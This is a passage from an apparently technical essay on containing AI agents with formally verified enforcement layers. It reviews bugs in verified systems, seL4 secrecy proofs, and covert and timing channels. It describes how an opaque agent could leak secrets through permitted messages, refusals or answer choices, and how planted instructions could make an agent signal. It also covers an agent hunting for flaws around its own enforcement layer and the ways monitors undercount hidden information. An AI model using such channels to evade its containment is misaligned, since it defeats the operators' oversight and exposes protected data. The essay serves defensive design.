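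Sison's group needed new proofs even for the easy case in which a signal is already waiting. Sison knows of no kernel project that has proved such a statement for calls that wait for another program. The closest is the CertiKOS kernel, where researchers verified a call that waits for input or output. Because of this gap, earlier researchers who verified the main loop of the seL4 Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, had to assume that the kernel's calls behave as expected.

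Sison reports a missing proof, not a bug, and says the proofs for some important cases are almost complete. Until they are finished, a verified layer on a verified kernel does not make a fully verified system, because the layer's proof assumes statements that the kernel's proof does not establish.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that run on several computers at once. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single reliable one. Chapar stores data on several servers and is meant to ensure that anyone who can see a reaction to a change can also see the change. All three have machine-checked proofs, but they also contain unverified code, called the shim layer, that connects the verified code to the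 network and the disk, much as Agenra's Python code connects its core to the tools.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code, wrote test cases and used a tool that disturbs network traffic and disk operations in ways the operating system permits. They worked for more than eight months and searched specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They found 16 bugs:

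| Location | Bugs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols, which the proofs cover | 0 | |
| Shim layer | 11 | Communication (5), disk operations (3), limits on memory and message size (3) |
| Verification tools | 3 | Tools reported success without a completed proof, or the prover failed to start |
| Specifications | 2 | A faulty program could pass verification |

Several of the shim bugs would be serious in an enforcement layer. Verdi's servers, for example, used line breaks to separate commands but did not handle line breaks inside a client's data, so a client could send one command that the server executed as several. If an enforcement layer passed approved requests to a tool in this way, it could approve and count one action while the tool performed two.

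In Chapar, a message that was too large to send could leave its first part in a standard library's buffer. The library could then attach this part to a later message, causing other servers to store data that no client had sent. An enforcement layer with this bug could check a message correctly and still send a different one.

Verdi could also lose data in a crash, because it deleted its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk. If the one-message layer lost its counter this way, it would restart at 0 and allow a second send. The theorem about the layer would still be true, because it describes a single run in which memory keeps its contents. Agenra's model also excludes resets.

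Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers each message exactly once, but the servers used a protocol that may lose or repeat messages. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which one client changes a value from "NA" to "Request", and a second client sees the request and writes "Reply". The network then repeats the packet that set the value to "NA", and the server applies it again. A third client now sees the reply but not the request, which Chapar was supposed to prevent.

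One crash occurred in verified code. After a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server used a function generated from verified code to list everything the first had missed, and ran out of stack memory. The function was correct as proved, but the proof did not consider how much memory it needed.

The bugs in the tools are the most worrying for anyone who relies on a proof, because they affect the claim that the software has been verified. IronFleet's distribution contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. The tool that managed the process stopped reading the output before it reached the crash report, and reported success. It would have accepted any program, including one that asserts something false. A related bug in Dafny's underlying verifier meant that Dafny reported no errors if the user interrupted it. Moon and Varshney also rely on Dafny, but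 its developers fixed this bug long ago. The part of the verifier that reasons about proofs was not at fault in either case.

The effect of a bug also matters for containment. Fonseca and colleagues classified six of the eleven shim bugs as only making servers crash or hang, and the other five as producing wrong results. If an enforcement layer crashes, the work stops but the agent is still contained, provided that no tool runs without the layer's approval. A layer that produces wrong results may allow actions it should refuse.

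Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems without proofs. Of the 555 confirmed bugs, 12 were in the protocols. The researchers warn against comparing bug totals with those of the verified systems, because the unverified systems have many complex features and far more users, and because they looked for bugs differently in the two groups. Still, each of the four had at least one protocol bug, and months of searching found none in the verified systems.

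### A verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof for most of the translation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compile each program with several compilers, run the compiled versions and compare the outputs. If one output differs from the rest, the compiler used for that version is probably wrong.

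"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. In CompCert, the testing found six bugs that produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for the verified part. One made a comparison between −1 and a logical value return false instead of true.

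Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the processor. When a function needed a lot of memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for this number, enough for values from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to catch any number that was out of range. The assembler did catch it, so no wrong program resulted, but the proof had been relying on a program it did not cover. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

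Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program, although it found such bugs in every other compiler tested. This is strong evidence, because Csmith was designed mainly to find middle-end bugs. It tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 it could no longer find any wrong-code bugs in the development version. But it did not generate some kinds of program, such as those with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

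CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to some of the code where the bugs had been. This is better than fixing each bug because it rules out the whole class. Yang and colleagues also name seL4 as a project that an incorrect compiler could undermine. That risk returns if an operator builds seL4 without the settings that the machine-code proof requires.

### A verified file system

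FSCQ is a file system with a proof that it recovers correctly from crashes. Mohan, Martinez and colleagues tested it in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018) by systematically generating short sequences of file operations. After each request to save data permanently, their tools simulated a power failure, let the file system recover, and checked whether the saved data was still there.

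Mohan and colleagues tested FSCQ and another verified file system, Yxv6, with only the 300 tests that consist of a single main operation. One test made FSCQ lose data that a program had explicitly asked it to save. The cause was an optimisation in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's verified part, which is translated into Haskell, to code written in C. FSCQ's developers fixed the bug. Mohan and colleagues report no bug in Yxv6.

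With up to 3.37 million tests per file system, they also found ten new bugs in two unverified Linux file systems, btrfs and F2FS, seven of which had been there since 2014. They ran about 254,000 tests on each of ext4 and xfs, two older file systems without proofs, and found no new bugs. The single bug in the file system with a proved core is too little evidence to rank the file systems, but it shows that users of such a system can still hit a failure that years of heavy use may have removed from unverified software.

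### How far the pattern supports premise 3

The three studies give the following picture:

| Verified software | Search | Found outside the proved guarantees | Violations of a proved guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | Over eight months of code review and testing | 16 bugs | None found |
| CompCert | About six processor-years of random programs | 6 bugs in the front end, 2 from the processor model | None found |
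| FSCQ | 300 short tests | 1 bug | None found |

seL4's own record, with defects in every class of unverified code but none in functional correctness since 2009, fits the same pattern.

The zeros in the last column are partly true by definition. If a theorem is valid and its assumptions hold, the software can't violate it, so the zeros would appear even if proofs prevented few bugs that mattered. They are informative when compared with results for similar software that has no proof. The middle ends of the other compilers had many wrong-code bugs, and all four unverified distributed systems had protocol bugs, so the proofs evidently covered code that people often get wrong.

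Fonseca and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Verified code violates its intended property only if the developers make an error in the program and another error, in the specification or the tools, hides it, whereas a single error in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure.

The studies are weaker evidence of how many bugs to expect in a new enforcement layer. They cover only six verified systems. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so their results can't show that those parts are safer than the shim layer. Researchers are also more likely to publish a search that finds bugs than one that doesn't, which may make verified software look worse than it is. But nobody has searched most verified software this thoroughly, so its bugs are missing from the count.

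The tests also differ from the requests an agent will send to an enforcement layer. Csmith's programs are random and Mohan and colleagues' tests follow a fixed scheme, while an agent can choose each request after seeing the result of the last one. An agent that has read the code may easily trigger a bug that random testing would hit once in a billion attempts.

The current agent layers probably resemble Verdi and Chapar more than today's seL4. They are new research software with few users, and their developers wrote each adapter for a single project. Until someone studies the agent layers themselves, it would be unwise to assume their adapters contain fewer mistakes than Verdi's shim layer did.

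Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs in components that typically have only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of the trusted base. Their testing toolkit, which runs the shim layer without the verified code and checks the properties that the proof assumes, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The developers of an agent layer could do the same by repeating requests, interrupting the layer between a decision and the tool call, filling the disk, and comparing what each tool receives with what the core approved. They could also give the proof tools a few false theorems to check that the tools reject them.

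Reducing the amount of unproved code also helps. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in its shim layer. They estimate that verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the shim bugs they found. In an agent layer, the corresponding code is the parser and the adapters that call the tools. This work has become more urgent. In 2026 AI systems were finding software flaws so quickly that organisations struggled to patch them, and a capable agent could search for flaws in the unproved code around its own enforcement layer.

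## Proofs of secrecy and the channels they leave out

A secret can still get out even if all the software around the enforcement layer works, so that the agent sends only what the layer has checked. Premise 4 is that information leaves only by channels included in the model of the system. Researchers have proved that, under strict conditions, seL4 doesn't leak secrets through information stored in the kernel. An agent running on it could still leak them, because the messages an agent is allowed to send are also a channel, and often the one that can carry the most information.

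### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program written by someone else, called the service, and has to give it confidential data to work on. If the service does the job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but if it passes the data to the program's owner, there is generally no sign of it. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it can't leak data to anyone except its caller. An agent that reads a private report is in the same position as the service.

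Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** use anything that the operating system keeps and that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy.
- **Covert channels** are not meant for communication at all, such as the load that the service puts on the machine.

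Later authors count storage channels as covert too. They call a covert channel a timing channel if the receiver has to measure when events happen, and a storage channel otherwise.

A program that may not call any other program is confined, but Lampson considered this rule impractical. A weaker rule lets the program call others that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system then has to be trusted, and its developers have to find and block every channel that runs through it. Lampson thought these channels were surprisingly numerous but finite, and doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

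For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. For example, the customer would work out the bill from the owner's published prices, and the operating system would make the service's load match what the customer had specified. Masking can take a lot of resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson also suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much information a covert channel can carry.

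### Why an opaque agent counts as a willing sender

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, call a channel a side channel if an attacker can use it to extract a secret from the innocent behaviour of the program that holds the secret. Other covert channels require a program on the inside that deliberately signals to the attacker. They assume that the attacker has such a program, because this is the worst case.

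Even if engineers measure an ordinary program's effect on a shared resource and find it too faint to reveal anything useful, a willing sender may be able to send much more through the same resource by choosing the behaviour that is easiest to observe and repeating it. Lampson pointed out that, by information theory, reliable communication is possible over a noisy channel however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero, although a faint effect makes the channel slow.

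An operator who treats an agent as opaque can't rule out deliberate signalling, because that would require an assumption about the model's aims, which the enforcement layer was supposed to make unnecessary. The model doesn't need harmful aims of its own, since instructions planted in a document can cause it to signal. A deliberate leak also needs a receiver who can observe the agent and interpret what it does, but whoever planted the instructions may be well placed to do both.

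### What seL4's secrecy theorem says

Murray and colleagues adopt this worst case. They assume that every program that runs after system setup is malicious and that all these programs work together. The attackers know the configuration and all the code, including the kernel's, but not the contents of the partitions whose secrets they want. A partition is a group of programs and memory that the policy treats as a unit.

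The policy on information comes from the graph of access rights used in the integrity proof. A partition can learn about anything it can read directly and anything the kernel reveals to it in response to system calls. The policy lets information flow from one partition to another if the first can affect anything the second can learn about. In the earlier example, Agent may read Library's memory and receive its notifications, so information may flow from Library to Agent but not back.

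The theorem compares two possible states of the system, *s* and *t*. Write *same(q, s, t)* if everything partition *q* can learn about is identical in both states. For the scheduler, which decides what runs next, *same* means that its own private state is identical. Let *sources(n, s, p)* be the partitions that may send information to *p*, directly or through others, during the next *n* steps from *s*. A step is either everything a partition does between two ticks of the timer or one turn of the scheduler. The property, which Murray and colleagues call nonleakage, is

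*same(scheduler, s, t)* and *same(q, s, t)* for every *q* in *sources(n, s, p)* ⇒ *same(p, s′, t′)*

for every partition *p*, every number of steps *n*, all states *s* and *t* that the system can reach, and all states *s′* and *t′* that can follow them after *n* steps. In words, only the scheduler and the partitions that may send information to *p* can make a difference to what *p* sees.

Suppose *s* and *t* differ only in a secret that Agent holds. The policy doesn't allow Agent to send information to Library, so Agent is not among Library's sources. The theorem then implies that Library observes the same thing in both cases, however long the system runs and whatever Agent does. It doesn't imply that Library's secrets stay hidden from Agent, because the policy allows information to flow from Library to Agent.

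The proof considers one step at a time. If the running partition may not send information to *p*, the step changes nothing in *p*, by the integrity theorem. If it may, Murray and colleagues had to prove that the kernel reads only data it is allowed to reveal. Some of the hardest cases were notifications between partitions, where they had to show that sending one does not reveal to the sender whether anyone is waiting to receive it.

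Suppose an agent, its enforcement layer and a program with network access run in three separate partitions. The policy lets information flow from the agent to the layer and from the layer to the network program, but not directly from the agent to the network program. The theorem guarantees that nothing about the agent's secrets reaches the network program until the layer has run. After that, the agent is among the network program's sources, and the theorem applies only to pairs of states in which the agent's secrets are the same, so it does not rule out those secrets leaking through the layer. A secrecy proof for the kernel can show that the agent has no storage channel around the layer, but a separate argument is needed about what passes through it.

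### What the theorem requires and what it cost

The theorem holds only for systems that meet several conditions, each of which closes a channel:

- **The partitions and the connections between them are fixed.** A set-up program creates them and then removes itself. The kernel runs the partitions according to a fixed timetable, so no partition can influence which one runs next.
- **Only the timer may interrupt the processor.** seL4 doesn't keep the interrupts of one partition apart from those of another. Device drivers therefore have to keep asking their devices whether anything has happened.
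- **Every capability that crosses a partition boundary has a protected copy.** The set-up program stores these copies where no partition can reach them.

The third condition addresses a channel that Murray and colleagues found while doing the proof. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. When one partition deletes its capability, the result can therefore depend on whether another partition still has one, and this difference can carry information. They report that nobody had explicitly considered this channel before, and that some of the channels they found surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The protected copy ensures that a shared object never loses its last capability, so partitions can never close a connection between them.

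The proof also assumes that the machine has one processor core, that no device uses direct memory access, and that partitions can't communicate through external devices. It treats the timetable and the passage of time as visible to every partition.

These conditions apply only at the boundaries of a partition. Inside it, programs can still allocate memory, exchange messages and pass capabilities to one another, and a partition can hold a complete copy of Linux. Agents start helpers and connect new tools as they work, so an operator could give an agent a flexible environment inside one partition and keep its connection to the enforcement layer fixed. Tools that depend on ordinary network and disk hardware would be harder to accommodate.

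The work took 21 months and about 51 person-months: 2 person-months to add the scheduler, 23 to make the specification more precise, and 26 for the secrecy proofs. The total was about five times the effort of the integrity and confinement proofs, but only a sixth of the effort of the original functional correctness proof. Murray and colleagues changed the kernel's C code only to add the new scheduler and to make one small change that simplified verification. The main practical result was an exact list of the features that must not be available between partitions.

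### A correct program can still reveal a secret

The 23 person-months spent on the specification were necessary because refinement does not always preserve secrecy, as Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit showed. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) calls this the refinement paradox. It arises when the specification leaves a choice open and the implementation uses the secret to make that choice.

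The specification of the one-message layer has the same weakness. Before any message has gone out, it permits the layer to either allow or refuse a request. An enforcement layer often holds the secrets it protects, so a faulty layer could allow the first message only if, according to the confidential report, a merger will go ahead. It would never send two messages, and the refinement proof would succeed, but the recipient could learn about the merger from whether a message arrived. Requiring the layer to allow the first request removes this weakness.

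In seL4, the open choices were places where the abstract specification did not determine something that programs could observe. The C code made some of these choices using kernel data that the specification did not describe, and each such case showed up in the secrecy proof as a possible storage channel. The team added detail to the specification until it determined everything programs could observe, then repaired the earlier proofs to match. Some choices remain open in the specification, but Murray and colleagues proved that the kernel never reveals their outcome to a program.

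With this approach, the theorem also covers storage in the C code that the specification leaves out. If the kernel revealed anything from that storage, the leak would show up as an undetermined result, and the proof would fail. The theorem can still miss storage that the kernel never reads. Murray and colleagues give the example of a new processor with extra registers, the small stores inside a processor, which the kernel fails to clear when it switches partitions. The proof might still succeed because its model of the processor would not contain those registers.

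*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) instead builds secrecy into the definition of refinement. It uses two conditions on single steps that together imply noninterference. An implementation counts as a security-preserving refinement only if it meets both conditions whenever the specification does. If the specification meets both, a program that reveals a secret can't qualify, but there is more to prove about each refinement.

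Neither approach makes a model of the system complete. Buckley and colleagues explain that a specification can't always determine everything that affects an observer, because manufacturers deliberately leave much of a processor's internal behaviour undefined. The developers of seL4 therefore write that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

### How much a permitted message can carry

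An agent with no hidden channel can still leak data through the messages it is allowed to send. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) argues that looking for covert channels makes little sense under policies that let users decide whether to release their data, because a malicious program running on a user's behalf can release that data through ordinary requests. If an agent may send free text to outsiders, its operator should worry about the text before subtler signals.

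The limit that Metere calculated for a list of actions extends to everything an observer can tell apart. If a call has *k* distinguishable outcomes, including the outcome that nothing happens, it can reveal at most log₂ *k* bits. Over *n* calls, the observer sees one of at most *kⁿ* sequences, which can reveal at most

*n × log₂ k* bits.

This holds for an opaque agent because it depends only on what the layer lets through. People can count the different outputs that a fixed boundary allows, even though nobody can usefully analyse how likely a language model is to produce each one.

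Suppose an agent has read about a merger and may contact Bob once each working day to arrange a meeting. The table shows the limit under four rules. It assumes that Bob can't learn anything from the time of day a message arrives.

| What the layer allows | Outcomes Bob can distinguish | Limit per day | Limit over 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 characters of free text, using 95 different characters | About 95¹⁰⁰⁰ | 6,570 bits | 131,000 bits |
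| One of 16 meeting times, or no message | 17 | 4.1 bits | 82 bits |
| A time chosen by the layer, or no message | 2 | 1 bit | 20 bits |
| A standard message from the layer every day, whatever the agent does | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the last two rows, the layer does what Lampson called masking. In the third row, the agent can still leak one bit a day by choosing whether to ask for a message. The last row removes this leak, but the agent no longer contributes anything to the message.

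These figures are upper limits. An honest agent reveals far less, and even a dishonest one may not use the full capacity. The limits also don't measure how much harm a given number of bits would do. A message with 17 possible outcomes can multiply an observer's chance of guessing a secret by at most 17. That hardly helps someone guess a long random password, but the same message is more than enough to reveal whether a merger is going ahead, which takes only one bit.

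Fixed message formats still leave a covert channel if the agent can choose among several acceptable answers. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) studies agents that secretly coordinate through messages that comply with the policy. If the policy accepts *M* answers to a task, the agent's choice among them can carry about log₂ *M* bits, even if each answer has only one permitted form. Tailor's protocol therefore also limits the choice among equally acceptable answers, using a public rule that the agent can't influence. A small program checks each message and rejects any that breaks the rules.

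Tailor proves that if the leakage from each message is limited, the total over a conversation is at most the sum of those limits, even if the agents adapt to earlier messages. The theorem also needs a separately justified figure for leakage through timing, tools and other paths that the rules don't fully close. In the strictest tests, programs trained to recover the hidden information did no better than guessing, but other programs might do better, and Tailor does not treat the tests as a proof. Recovery was easier in planning and tool-use tasks, where agents have more acceptable alternatives. The strict mode is slow, with a median of 27.5 seconds per message.

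### What a refusal reveals

An enforcement layer also sends information back to the agent, which learns whether each request succeeded. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that asks for a protected salary record. The layer refuses, so the agent receives none of the record's contents. But the agent may infer from the refusal that the record exists and that someone considers it sensitive, and it can mention this in a later message that the policy allows. A long series of requests could reveal a good deal about what a company is protecting, even if one refusal reveals little.

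Systems that label data, such as FIDES, can miss this because a refused call returns no data to label. Chinaei's monitor records each refusal as an event and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. Nobody can trace that influence through the model, so this is a guess based on the order of events. The monitor may block harmless calls, and a refusal may still influence the agent long after the next call. Chinaei tested only three attack scenarios, all of which the monitor stopped, and doesn't claim that it enforces full noninterference.

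Two simpler measures limit the damage. The layer can give the same refusal whether a record is protected or doesn't exist, which reduces the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. It can also limit the number of refusals in a session. If each request to a protected system can end in only two ways, the agent can learn at most 50 bits from 50 requests. The layer still has to explain some refusals so that the agent can correct honest mistakes. The lists of remedies that made APPA more useful also leak information, since each remedy reveals something about the policy.

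### Counting what goes in and what comes out

A monitor that watches a single run can't enforce noninterference, but it can limit how much information leaks, because "the total never exceeds the limit" is a safety property. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a design for agents at Amazon that has not yet been implemented. For each kind of secret, such as payroll data, the system would keep two totals. One counts the bytes of that kind that the agent has read. The other counts every byte the agent sends after reading any of it, since any of those bytes might carry the secret. The leak can't exceed the smaller total.

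For example, an agent reads 64 bytes of confidential data and sends two 50-byte requests. It has sent 100 bytes, but it can't reveal more than the 64 it read, so the limit is 64 bytes. If it had sent only one request, the limit would be 50 bytes.

The limit on the total the agent has read is more reliable than the limit on the total it has sent. The reading limit applies to every channel, including timing channels, because an agent can't reveal data it never received. The sending limit covers only the bytes that someone counted, so it misses anything an observer can learn from the agent's decision to stay silent. An operator who worries about unknown channels should therefore concentrate on giving the agent less to read.

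Eisenach and colleagues also describe a way to use secrets while releasing very little. One agent holds the secrets but has no network access. A second agent, which has network access but no secrets, offers the first a menu of *N* options. The first agent replies only with its choice, which reveals at most log₂ *N* bits (eight bits for 256 options), however much it has read. For this limit to hold, the second agent must understand the menu without further help, and the system must separately count any secret information used to write the options. The system would also count the information agents send each other, so an agent couldn't avoid the limit by passing secrets through a helper.

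A second proposal limits the rate instead of the total. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills at a fixed rate. The monitor estimates how much hidden information a message could carry and deducts that amount. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. If the allowance holds *B* bits and refills at *r* bits per hour, it lets through at most *B + rT* bits in *T* hours. An allowance of 100 bits that refills at 10 bits per hour would let through at most 340 bits in a day.

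This total is only as good as the estimates. Eisenach and colleagues count every byte against the allowance, which gives a safe upper limit, but ordinary work soon uses up the allowance. Metere's monitor counts what its scanner detects, which blocks less work but may count too little if the agent hides information in a way the scanner doesn't recognise. An operator also has to add together the allowances for all destinations that the same person might observe. Metere doesn't aim to prove that nothing leaks, because an agent can always reveal one bit by deciding whether to send a message.

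### How much leakage is acceptable

The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria from the 1980s judged covert channels by their bandwidth. The National Computer Security Center said that channels above 100 bits per second seemed out of place in a secure system, because many older computer terminals ran at about that speed. Channels of up to 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Developers were to make the use of storage channels faster than 0.1 bits per second auditable, and could ignore anything slower.

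The limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second reflect the performance lost by closing channels and a general judgement about what most users could accept. The Center's 1993 guide admits that they do not rest on any specific policy. It argues that the right limit depends on what the system protects, and gives two examples.

In the first case, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak one image in about 200 seconds, or less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour. The guide considers this threat negligible, partly because auditors would probably notice a channel that ran for so long. In the second case, a system uses 64-bit encryption keys that last for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in less than 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. The acceptable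 rates in the two cases differ by a factor of five million.

Even the stricter limit is too high. At 0.002 bits per second, a whole 64-bit key would take almost nine hours to leak, but an attacker needs only part of it. After seven hours, the channel could have leaked about 50 bits, leaving roughly 12,000 possible keys. A computer could try them all almost instantly, with an hour left before the key expires. A limit should be low enough that the part of the secret that stays hidden is still hard to guess.

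An agent that sends one 1,000-character message each minute can convey up to about 110 bits per second through permitted output, which is more than the rate the old criteria considered inappropriate for a covert channel. If the agent can only choose from the menu of 16 meeting times, leaking 64 bits would take at least 16 working days. Audit logs help enforce such limits because they record how many messages an agent sent and to whom. But the guide warns that logs can't generally show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the information first.

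For some secrets, no limit on the rate is low enough. If the secret is whether a merger will go ahead, a channel of 0.002 bits per second could reveal it in less than ten minutes, and one message to Bob could reveal it at once. To protect such a secret from an opaque agent, an operator has to keep the agent either from reading it or from influencing anything that outsiders can see.

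## Timing, processors and the limits of the hardware model

Premise 5 is that the hardware behaves as modelled. A proof about software contains only a mathematical description of the processor that runs it. Real processors and memory chips differ from such descriptions in several known ways, and researchers have measured how much information some of these differences leak.

### What an attack on the machine does to a proof

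Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish deductive statements from inductive ones. A theorem about a formal model is deductive because it follows logically from definitions and axioms. The statement "This computer keeps the report secret" is inductive because it concerns the physical world, and only observations can support it. No observation can refute a sound deduction, so an attack on a verified system may leave its theorem true and show only that the model doesn't match the machine.

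Memory chips store bits in rows of tiny cells, and accessing some rows very often can change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. Formal models usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. seL4's integrity theorem, for instance, can show that an agent never writes to the enforcement layer's memory. Rowhammer could change a bit there without any such write, and the theorem would still be true.

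Spectre broke an assumption about the cache, a small, fast store where the processor keeps copies of recently used memory. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a line of code that reads an entry from a list only if the entry's position is within the list. They explain that someone could model the cache and prove that this code changes only the parts of the cache that can hold the list and two other variables. But many processors guess the result of the check and continue before the check finishes. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but whatever it fetched from beyond the end of the list leaves a trace in the cache, which another program may detect by timing its own memory accesses. Before Spectre became public in January 2018, a careful engineer might have relied on the proof. A better model can include this guessing, but it may still omit processor features that researchers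 have not yet discovered.

Manufacturers sometimes leave a processor's behaviour unspecified on purpose. The ARM reference manual labels the behaviour of some instructions in rare cases "UNPREDICTABLE" and some results "UNKNOWN", and an UNKNOWN value may vary from one moment to the next. Another research group proved that programs on one version of ARM can't leak information to each other through registers and memory. In their model of about 7,000 lines, an UNKNOWN value is always the same constant. Murray and van Oorschot think this difference is probably harmless for isolation, because the manual also forbids such values from revealing data that the program couldn't otherwise obtain. But someone could use the same model to prove that an instruction always returns the same UNKNOWN value, which the manual doesn't guarantee for a real chip. Whether a model is accurate enough therefore depends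 on the property being proved.

People who rely on a proof can easily miss such details. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to teach it. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable".

### How researchers measured timing channels on seL4

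seL4's proofs of secrecy don't cover timing channels because the approach behind them "has no concept of time", as Heiser, Klein and Murray put it in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019).

*The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) reports about 2,000 hours of observations on seL4, collected over a year. In the main experiment, two programs, a sender and a receiver, took turns on one processor core. They had no shared memory or storage channel, but they used the same cache. The more memory the sender used during its turn, the more of the receiver's data it pushed out of the cache, and the less work the receiver got done in its next turn. The receiver could therefore estimate how much memory the sender had used, and the sender could convey a message by varying that amount.

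To measure such a channel, Cock and colleagues built a channel matrix. It has a column for everything the sender can do, a row for everything the receiver can observe, and in each cell the probability of that observation given that action. If all the columns are the same, the receiver learns nothing. The following small matrix is for a sender with two choices and a receiver that identifies the right one 90% of the time:

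| | Sender uses little memory | Sender uses a lot of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver gets a lot done | 90% | 10% |
| Receiver gets little done | 10% | 90% |

Information theory gives the capacity of this channel as

*1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53* bits per observation.

With 333 observations per second, as in most of the experiments, the bandwidth would be about 177 bits per second. The real matrix for the Exynos4412, an ARM chip from 2012, had 32,768 columns and 45,000 rows. Each observation revealed about 7 bits, and the bandwidth was about 2,400 bits per second.

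Cock and colleagues then tried two defences. Cache colouring gives each program memory that uses a separate part of the cache, so that neither can push out the other's data. The kernel also has to flush, or clear, the smallest caches whenever it switches programs, because colouring can't divide them. Instruction-based scheduling ends each turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so the receiver can't use the length of its turn as a clock. This only helps if the receiver has no other clock. The table gives the measured bandwidth in bits per second:

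| Processor | Released | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 (ARM) | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| E6550 (Intel) | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730 (ARM) | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 (ARM) | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Exynos4412 (ARM) | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

On the Exynos4412 with cache colouring, flushing one more component reduced the leak rate from 27 to 25 bits per second. At that rate, a program could leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in about 41 seconds.

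Random variation makes even a closed channel appear to leak slightly, so Cock and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of measurements from a channel with no capacity. For the experiment that measured 27 bits per second, the highest apparent bandwidth in the simulations was 15, so the leak was almost certainly real. That experiment's data cover 200 hours of observation. However long researchers measure, they cannot detect a leak below the detection threshold, so measurement can never rule out every leak, as a proof of secrecy would.

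### Why the defences worked less well on newer processors

Both defences depend on processor behaviour that manufacturers don't document, and which has become less precise as processors have become more complex. Instruction-based scheduling requires the processor to interrupt the program after an exact number of instructions. The Exynos4412 interrupted it up to 120 clock cycles late, apparently because it waited for a pause, such as a delay in fetching data. How late it was depended on how much of the cache the sender had used. A variation of a few dozen cycles in a turn of 100,000 instructions was enough for a channel of 400 bits per second.

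Cache colouring failed because the programs also competed for a store of recent address translations, which colouring can't divide. Flushing this store removed that leak, but a smaller one remained, and Cock and colleagues couldn't find its source.

They also found a new channel in the cycle counter, which programs read to count elapsed clock cycles. On the AM3358, the counter seemed to miss a cycle whenever the processor mispredicted which instruction would come next. Because the programs shared the counter, one could influence the value the other read, which created a channel that carried 1,100 bits per second. The operating system can close it by giving each program its own virtual counter.

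Another result shows that a measured bandwidth should not be treated as a limit. With cache colouring, the leak on the AM3358 was 5 bits per second. When the researchers changed how the receiver read the clock, a tiny variation made its measurement jump to a much larger value. This removed the noise, and the bandwidth rose to 2,900 bits per second. The first figure applied only to one receiver's method, and a capable agent may find a better method than the researchers did. For the same reason, Cock and colleagues prefer defences that remove the underlying variation to those that add random noise.

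### Time protection

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) proposed that operating systems should isolate programs in time, as they already do in memory, and built this into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel partitions the hardware it can, flushes the rest when it switches between partitions, and pads each switch to a fixed length.

The kernel partitions the large caches by colouring. It must also partition itself, because its own code and data occupy the cache and can reveal which requests another program made. Ge and colleagues measured a leak of 395 bits per second with a shared kernel on an Intel processor, even though they had coloured the programs' own memory. The leak was negligible after they gave each partition its own copy of the kernel.

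The components inside a processor core are too small to divide between programs, so the kernel flushes them. They include the innermost caches, the store of address translations and the circuits that predict the next instruction. Flushing returns them to a state that doesn't depend on what the last program did.

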